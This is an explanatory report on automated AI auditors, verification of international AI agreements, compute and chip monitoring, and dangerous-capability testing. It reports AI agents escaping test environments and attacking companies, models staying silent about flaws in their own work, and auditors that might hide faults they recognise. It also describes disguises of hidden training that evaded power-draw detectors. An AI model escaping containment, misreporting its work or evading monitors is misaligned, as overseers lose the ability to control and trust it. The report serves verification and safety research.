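# Automated AI auditors: which AI risks AI systems can monitor, and how far their findings can be trusted

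## What an automated AI auditor is and why it is proposed

An automated AI auditor is an AI system that examines another AI system, its records or its developer, and reports whether someone has broken a rule or whether a danger is present. It is typically a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with instructions, software tools and access to the material it must check. The target model is the AI model being examined. The inspected party is the company or state whose models, data or sites the auditor examines. The verifier is whoever wants to know whether that party has kept the rule, such as a regulator or a rival government.

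Developers already use language models to spot misuse of their products and to read the written reasoning of other models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) to look for bad behaviour in its new models, though "with many limitations", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Under the larger proposal, AI auditors would do much of the work for AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, does for nuclear material, and governments would rely on their findings.

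An automated AI auditor is itself an AI, but the press often uses "AI auditor" and "AI evaluator" for people. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes human professionals who test AI and were the subject of two laws California's governor had just signed.

### Four kinds of checking

If a rule barred companies from releasing any model that gives real help with building a biological weapon, at least four different activities could be called checking compliance.

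Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and scoring its answers. The scores describe how that model performed on those tasks at that time. Monitoring starts once the model is in use. The monitor reads real requests and replies, or the transcripts of agents. A transcript is the log of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, its actions and their results, and its written reasoning if the developer keeps it.

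An audit of an organisation checks whether the company ran the evaluation at all, whether the model it tested was the same one it released, and whether anybody acted on a bad score. Auditors need emails, access rights and the memories of staff to establish this, because even a perfect test of the model would not reveal it.

Verifying compliance with an agreement is the most demanding task, because the finding has to convince someone who has reason to disbelieve it. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, says the verifier must check both that the activity the inspected party declares is accurately reported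 and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared activity, such as a second model training in a data centre that nobody mentioned. It adds that a scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational cheat will exploit that part. An auditor that is excellent at examining declared models may therefore not strengthen the scheme as a whole if hiding a data centre is easy.

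An AI could plausibly do some of the work in each activity, but a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. Most experiments with AI auditors concern evaluation and monitoring, while most of the political proposals concern verification.

### How to score an auditor

An auditor can miss real violations or flag innocent cases, so describing its errors takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. How likely a flagged case is to be a real violation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real violations.

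Imagine 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a real violation, so that the base rate is 1%. The auditor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. It flags 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent transcripts, which makes 495. A human who opens all 585 flagged transcripts will find a real violation in about 15% of them. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is

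*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, the same auditor flags 9 of them along with about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Serious violations are presumably rare, so this is the case to worry about. With the original 100 violations, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave only about 10 false alarms alongside the 90 correct flags. Falsely accusing a nuclear-armed state could do much more harm than falsely accusing a company, which is a reason to ask for the false-positive rate first.

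Computing any of these rates requires ground truth, an independent record of the right answer for each case. Researchers usually create it by planting violations themselves, then count how many the auditor finds. But a planted violation may be easier to find than one that a capable adversary has worked to hide.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to an AI inspector

The idea of inspecting AI came before the idea of using AI to do it. It was modelled on arms control, where inspection has sometimes substituted for trust. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the IAEA starts from states' declarations of their nuclear material, which inspectors then check on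 site.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. For any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* names the writers as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all founders of OpenAI, and adds that the authority could also restrict a system's deployment.

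The IAEA is now the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A common objection is that the IAEA's findings are believable because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore lack what made its findings believable. Inspections may also take a long time to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours an international AI agency with inspections as an eventual goal, notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

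In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using AI inspectors instead of human ones. Their main subject is deterrence. They expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give its owner dominance, and they want to keep that standoff from escalating into wider conflict. A state that cannot see into a rival's data centre might attack one that only runs a consumer chatbot. Inspection would let it tell the difference, but would also expose secrets. They therefore suggest AI verifiers that would analyse code and commands on site and return only a short report or a compliance verdict. This could reveal nothing except whether the facility is creating new destabilising models. They argue that humans could not do this as easily, because they may learn or leak something.

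This passage is one paragraph that describes the idea as "speculative but increasingly plausible" and gives no design or error rate, though people sometimes cite it as though it were a plan. I would emphasize "speculative", at least for 2025.

### Three ways to run a test

A few months later, the RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical layers all leave open who or what runs the tests on the inspected party's models, data and code. The paper distinguishes three options for this role, and AI auditors are one of them rather than a separate layer.

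Hard-coded tests are programs whose every step the verifier has specified in advance. Both sides can read the program before it runs, and it does the same thing each time. The difficulty is that the programmers must anticipate whatever the inspected party might submit, including code written to fool them.

Human auditors can design each test around the result of the last one, but to do so they have to see intermediate results, each of which reveals some of the inspected party's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a range of access, from auditors who receive a single yes or no to auditors who receive as much information as they ask for. The verifier could restrict the flow of information, or even physically isolate volunteer auditors for the length of the inspection.

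AI auditors would also improvise, and could do so inside a sealed computer. The agent would see the intermediate results, choose its next test and send out only its conclusion, and the operators would then wipe its memory. The paper says it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for this, and it expects logistical and cybersecurity problems. Its own technical designs conservatively assume hard-coded tests, in case neither kind of auditor is available.

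Events in 2026 made inspection more urgent but didn't settle who should do it. After AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In October, around 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports (Report, citing Reuters, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up the development of verification technology now, so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement later if they wanted one. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, sees little hope of a binding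 treaty for now and proposes an international standards body instead.

### The case for AI auditors

The simplest argument for AI auditors is that there can be too much evidence for people to read. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated one of the 2026 attacks, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and some 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to help and spent roughly $400,000 on it. At an ordinary reading pace, one person would need around 50 hours to read a million-token transcript. With this much evidence, the realistic alternatives to using AI are to have people read a small sample or to leave it all unread.

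Speed also matters, because a correct finding can arrive too late. Alan Shark, a public-policy scholar, argues in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* that AI auditors could work in real time and flag problems as they arise. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues more broadly that AI capabilities grow rapidly while the capacity to check them does not, a gap he calls "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who runs an AI company, proposes public, standardised testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks. An auditor made from a language model has an advantage here because it can improve along with the models it examines.

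Automated auditors are also proposed because there are too few human experts. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025. An audit also needs many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must include every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. Development teams can be large. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 listed contributors to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

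But Chiodo's experience also limits the argument. He says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. An AI auditor can read the million documents, but it does much less to meet the need for access to people. It is an open question whether staff would speak frankly to a machine that their employer had let in.

Erasable memory is the one argument for AI auditors that is unique to AI. More money could hire more, faster and better-trained human readers, but it could not make them forget what they had read. A state that would never let a rival's engineers study its most valuable model might let in a program that examines everything, reports one word and is then deleted. For this to work, both sides must be able to confirm that the program was the one they agreed on and that it was really deleted. But the less the auditor reports,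 the less the verifier has to check it with, and a one-word verdict from a machine is about the hardest kind of finding to dispute or to trust.

### The auditor may share the faults it looks for

The main objection is that an AI auditor is built with the same methods, and often by the same companies, as the models it inspects. Route Fifty warns that two models with similar training data may repeat each other's biases instead of exposing them. Transformer raises a more serious long-term concern, that models that help build their successors will pass on their blind spots and the errors may compound in ways nobody can detect.

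An auditor helps less when it misses the same faults as the model it audits. Suppose a target model misses 10% of the faults in its own work, and the auditor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% get past both, and the auditor may make people more confident in the work without catching anything new. A second auditor checking the first does not help if it also misses those faults.

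Some evidence suggests that the overlap is only partial. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified at once when asked directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attributes this silence to training, in which a model loses reward for pointing out flaws in its own work. An auditor whose only task is to find flaws in another model's work has no such reason to keep quiet. This is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but offers little reassurance about faults that neither model can recognise, or that the auditor recognises and hides. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators had a similar worry about how they could know that their AI was giving them a true account of what the other AI had done.

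How much of an inspectorate's work AI could take over therefore depends on two questions. The first is which risks leave evidence that an AI can read. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks it may be very feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres, and very difficult to tell whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing it down. Rules can create some of the missing evidence. For instance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems working on chips or algorithms should keep logs that a trusted verifier can open. The second question is why a sceptic who trusts neither the inspected party nor the AI that inspected it should believe the result.

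## What nuclear inspectors do, and how far AI could do the same for chips and training runs

Nuclear material is hard to make or move without leaving evidence. It has weight and gives off radiation, and a country that wants more of it needs large and unusual factories. The IAEA built its inspection system, called safeguards, around these facts. AI has one ingredient that is similarly physical, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Many proposals for an AI inspectorate therefore begin by tracking chips and limiting how much computing anyone may put into a model. How well this would work depends on which parts of the nuclear system would also work for chips.

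### How the IAEA checks a country

A country under safeguards first declares its nuclear material. Each facility files an itemised list giving the type, quantity, form and exact location of its material, and notes any change since the last list. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) counts this list among 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries, and considers whether each could have an equivalent for AI.

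The agency then does the bookkeeping. Over a given period,

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and ends with 507 kg. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or a slightly wrong scale, so inspectors compare the gap with the measurement error they expect. They also compare it with 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount of plutonium from which somebody could make a bomb.

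Inspectors can't stay in every storeroom, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container, and the camera footage shows who came into the room. On later visits, the inspectors also check the seals and cameras for signs of tampering.

Inspectors use environmental sampling to find undeclared nuclear work. They wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories search for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are very hard to clean away, and their composition can show that a plant enriched uranium further than its operators admitted.

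Inspectors count items on site, measure some of them and compare the results with the declaration. They also visit buildings under construction to check that nobody is adding hidden rooms or piping.

Finally, the agency reaches a judgement about the country as a whole, roughly once a year. According to Krawec, analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and information from other governments. She thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. A state that lies in its declaration has to make the lie agree with the inspectors' measurements and with everything outsiders can find out.

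AI already plays a small part in this last step. The IAEA's Open Source Information System uses keywords to collect news reports, company announcements, social media posts and journal articles twice a day. Software tags each item with the country, facility and stage of nuclear production it concerns, and AI ranks the items by their predicted relevance to safeguards. Analysts then review the entries by hand, discarding useless ones and correcting wrong tags, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. People still draw the conclusions. The same kind of sorting would suit camera footage of a storeroom where nothing happens for months. An AI auditor that examines a rival's code and returns a verdict would have a far bigger role than AI has in either of these tasks.

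### What carries over to AI

Krawec judged each tool by how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could exist. Of the three she discussed in detail, a public database of open-source information about AI scored high, because independent researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reporting, in which developers publish extra information such as summaries of their computing use, scored medium. A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, including memory and cooling systems, scored low, because it needs an authority with the power to demand it.

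The easier tools also constrain cheats the least, because a company that wants to hide a training run can decline to volunteer information and keep the project out of the news.

Some of the physical tools carry over quite directly. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras in data centres, which usually have security cameras already, and checks during construction for hidden rooms that could hold chips. They class both as supplements because neither would be enough on its own.

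Inspectors could also keep an inventory of chips, as they do of plutonium. A chip can't be in two places at once, and nearly all advanced chips pass through a handful of firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all of them, only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits, and three firms make the fast memory they need. The paper concludes that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

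But an inspector who knows where a chip is still can't tell what it has been used for, and chips have no equivalent of environmental sampling. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. CSET's 2021 study of AI in weapons listed this among the main obstacles to inspection. The chip's power use might have revealed the training, but only if someone was recording it at the time.

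Finished models are even harder to account for. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so no account shows a gap, as it would if 3 kg of plutonium left a store. The *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, observes that many policy goals may require monitoring every copy of a model in use. It considers this difficult but perhaps possible if developers can keep the model safe from theft in a small number of data centres. Inspectors would have no way to account for a stolen copy.

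AI also has no physical quantity that corresponds to danger, as critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out. The nearest thing is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More operations tend to produce a more capable model, but MIRI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule like "fewer than X FLOP" may not prevent the harmful capabilities it is aimed at. Eight kilograms of plutonium are about as dangerous as they were fifty years ago, but better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a given AI capability needs. A limit that makes sense today will therefore have to come down later, and a lower limit is harder to monitor.

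### Checking the training runs that a company declares

Baker and colleagues adapted their account of where violations can occur from one the IAEA uses. A violation can be in work the company declares, in undeclared work at a data centre the inspectors know about, or in a data centre they don't know about.

For declared work, the company would hand over its models, training data and code, through technology that keeps them confidential, along with an account of how it made each model. The account could be false, or it could accurately describe a violation that the company hopes nobody will notice. For example, a company might honestly submit a huge training dataset that contains forbidden biological sequences.

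AI auditors look well suited to catching the honest violation. They could search all of the data, read the code and check whether the logs match the declaration. They could also do the arithmetic. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A company that declares 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens has declared about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is just under a limit of 10²⁴. If the logs show that the model read 3 trillion tokens, the true figure is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ and the company has broken the rule. An auditor with some general knowledge could catch cruder lies too. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

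A false account is harder to detect, because reading the records cannot establish that they are genuine. A company could write consistent logs for a training run that never took place. The main remedy is for the verifier to repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on chips it trusts and check whether the results roughly match. A company might still be able to fake results that it never computed, so the verifier also needs tests designed to detect fakes.

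Another remedy is to have the chips sign a record of everything they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this, since individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers. They estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Until chips are secure enough, an AI auditor could compare a company's records thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether they came from the chips.

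### Reading a sample or reading everything

Inspectors usually check a sample. If there are *N* records, *d* of them show a violation and the inspector reads *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no violation. With 1,000 records, 10 violations and 100 records read, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. (This assumes that the inspector recognises a violation on seeing it.)

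To raise the chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 260 records. If only one of the 1,000 records contains a violation, reading 100 gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading 950. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing because methods that depend on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell a small violation from noise.

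An AI could read all 1,000 records, which removes the sampling gap but introduces the AI's own errors. If the AI catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant records, the chance of finding a single violation rises from 10% to 90%. That improvement is well worth the roughly 50 false alarms that people would have to check.

The same auditor would almost certainly catch at least one of ten violations if its misses were independent, but they probably aren't. A company is likely to hide all ten in the same way, so an AI that can't detect that method may miss them all, and rereading the records wouldn't help.

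It would make sense, then, for the AI to read every record and for people to read a random sample of those it passed. Suppose the AI misses all ten violations and flags 50 innocent records. A sample of 100 from the remaining 950 would still contain at least one violation about 67% of the time. The sample would also let the verifier estimate how often the AI misses violations, which the AI can't do by itself.

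Neither method helps if the company never recorded the forbidden run.

### Undeclared work in a known data centre

The natural way to look for unrecorded work is to account for computing time as inspectors account for plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 6.8 million, 400,000 chip-hours are left over. During those hours, the chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have been used for undeclared training.

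A gap of that size is large compared with the compute limits in some proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 400,000 chip-hours amount to about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A discrepancy of less than 6% in one month's accounts could therefore hide more than half the compute needed to reach the ban threshold, or more than fifty runs just large enough to need approval.

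Sensors might narrow the gap, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether a chip's power draw reveals what it is doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from the other work with 97% accuracy, on models absent from its training data. Gargiulo then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector hardened against disguises, but given no examples of the disguise being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

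*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a similar test that used measurements reported by the chip itself. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the test was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but that detection fell to 43% for one disguise the software had not seen before. Gargiulo's detector had a similar weakness, with detection between 48% and 88%, until a second test restored it to at least 98%.

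Kimpson recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, so he did not need to anticipate how training might be disguised. On one H200 chip, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When run continuously over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training concealed within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

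This method depends on the quality of the first recording. When Kimpson left chip idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. That makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice. Other faults cause no false alarms to alert the verifier. If the operator corrupts the recording, for example, the monitor can miss hidden training while treating permitted work as normal. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these faults, but not all. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat this particular detector.

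One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The real figure could be very different. A rate based on a single alarm is little better than a guess, and a large training run would disturb thousands of chips at once, which a well-designed monitor could use to filter out false alarms. Kimpson trained a model of 168 million parameters on one chip, so the error rate in a full data centre is still unknown.

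The detectors in these experiments are small statistical programs that classify signals. An AI agent would be more useful after an alarm, when somebody has to compare the time of the alarm with the job logs, ask the operator for an explanation and decide whether the answer makes sense. With hundreds of alarms a day, a human team couldn't keep up with that work.

People would still have to install the sensors and make sure nobody tampers with them. Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error may require one sensor per chip, which means millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They also think that distinguishing training from inference is too coarse a test to verify most rules on its own. An agreement might allow some training and forbid the rest, and both could look the same on a power meter.

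### Data centres that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the parts of the problem and concluded that enforcement would break down first over hidden computing capacity. Inspectors can monitor the chips they know about with sensors and cameras, and in the worst case switch them off, but they can't do this in a building they don't know exists.

The public record of AI chips is already incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them, but the facilities that house only about 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten very large data centres.

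Satellites are most useful for finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and sheds its heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

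A more capable AI can't solve this, because images of smaller sites don't contain the evidence. There are also many more small sites to check. Estimates of how many data centres exceed 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, but between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. An AI that screened 20,000 sites with a false-positive rate of only 1% would send inspectors to about 200 innocent ones. These figures include only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres, and a cheat would presumably avoid that label.

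Larger sites can also escape detection if they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult but can't rule it out. A site with that many chips would draw about 130 megawatts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state might generate that much in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

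Underwater sites are possible too, but only under demanding conditions, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Satellites could probably track construction, especially with checks on suppliers, but finding a finished site would be much harder and might require underwater microphones. Underground sites are easier to maintain and to build unnoticed than underwater ones, but may be easier to find once finished. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build a data centre under water, so the builder would have to involve people who might reveal the project.

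AI could do something similar to the IAEA's yearly judgement about a whole country. It could compare chip sales with shipping records, building permits, new power connections and satellite images, and list the places where these sources disagree. A language model could read far more of this material, in more languages, than the IAEA's analysts can in an hour a day. Somebody would still have to visit the places on the list, and many of the best leads would probably come from people. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

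### How far limits on computing can be monitored

Experts disagree about how soon any of this could support an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Harack and colleagues see limited use for methods that one state can apply without the other's cooperation, because these reveal a rival's broad activity, such as its investments in chips and power, but not what the chips compute.

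MIRI's researchers are more optimistic about the technology. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, although advances in AI could weaken it. MIRI says inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips and set up cameras almost immediately. It admits that indirect signs such as power use are hard to make robust against determined cheating.

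I think most of this disagreement is about how much intrusion states would accept. MIRI's plan would put chips under monitoring and ban much training and research. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover this work without exposing it. Inspecting it that way needs equipment that doesn't exist yet, and much of the five years would go into building it. Verification could start much sooner if states were frightened enough to let a rival's inspectors walk through their data centres.

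The level of the limit matters at least as much. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that specify the size at which a training run becomes illegal, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three such limits, assuming the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
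|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A cheat would need close to 100,000 chips to break the highest limit within a year. Inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting the purchases, construction workers and electricity use involved. The cheat might spread the chips over a hundred small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become a practical way to train. The buildings would then be hard to spot, but the chips would still be missing from the sales records.

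Training a model past the lowest limit on training compute would take 1,000 chips running for a month, in a building that might pass for a supermarket. Scher and colleagues set their limit this low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They acknowledge that some existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

I expect monitoring to work reasonably well for very large training runs, once the sensors and trusted hardware exist, and poorly for small ones. AI auditors would make monitoring known sites cheaper and more thorough, but they can't do much about a hidden site that leaves almost no evidence. CSET quotes an old American standard for arms control, under which verification is good enough if it reveals a significant violation in time to respond. A hidden run that takes ten months gives the other side some time to find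 it and respond. With 1,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run could be over before anyone has inspected the site.

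## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Limits on computing power only indirectly address governments' main concern, which is what a finished model can do. Testers can examine this directly by giving the target model a task that only a dangerous model could complete, such as breaking into a well-defended network. AI already does much of the work in these tests. It does best in fields where a computer can check whether the target model succeeded. Such checks are mostly not possible in biology, where some of the gravest risks lie.

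### How a test runs

Somebody first has to write the tasks, which can be slow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures hacking ability on simulated networks. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, experts spent five months designing, building and securing one of these networks, called Zero Energy, and a model then broke into it on its first attempt.

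AI can produce simpler tasks much faster. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) had language models turn US court opinions into requests that a criminal might make of an AI agent. The models started with 5,770 opinions, set aside crimes in which a computer would have been little use, rewrote others as instructions and voted on whether each rewrite still described the original crime. The researchers read 30 of the 836 tasks that passed and found that 26 kept the illegal intent. The other four were no longer clearly illegal in themselves, though they would still have helped somebody commit the crime. With that many doubtful cases, people need to read a sample of the tasks before anyone relies on scores from them.

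The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the best performance they can from the target model. They give it software tools, clear instructions and plenty of time, and they may switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI does this to find out what a model can really do, and in one exercise it also allowed internet access, which a human attacker would have. Performance also depends heavily on how many tokens the model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and the strongest model was still improving at that limit.

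Running the attempts takes hardly any human work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt at Zero Energy by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Software can also set the number of attempts. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough.

A program may then check each attempt against a fixed answer. Alternatively, a second language model, known as a judge, may read the transcript and score it. Finally, somebody has to draw a conclusion from the scores. A language model could draft that conclusion, but it may misread what happened. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

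### Breaking into simulated networks

Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to score automatically. AISI builds simulated networks of machines and services, which it calls cyber ranges. In most of them, experts have arranged a chain of weaknesses that the attacker must work through. Software can record whether the attacker reaches the goal.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers also count the steps each model completes, so they can compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged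 16.

A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones.

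AISI then set a much harder problem, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. The goal was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts for Zero Energy below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each true success rate, assuming the attempts were independent.

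| Range | Model | Complete solutions | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

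Ten attempts are too few to show that the May version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones than the April version. The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer, and it also appears in a test with many separate tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

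The software records only whether the model reached the goal. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. The recorded successes were real, but the task was easier than AISI had intended. Somebody had to look at how the models succeeded to discover this, and an AI auditor could do some of this checking.

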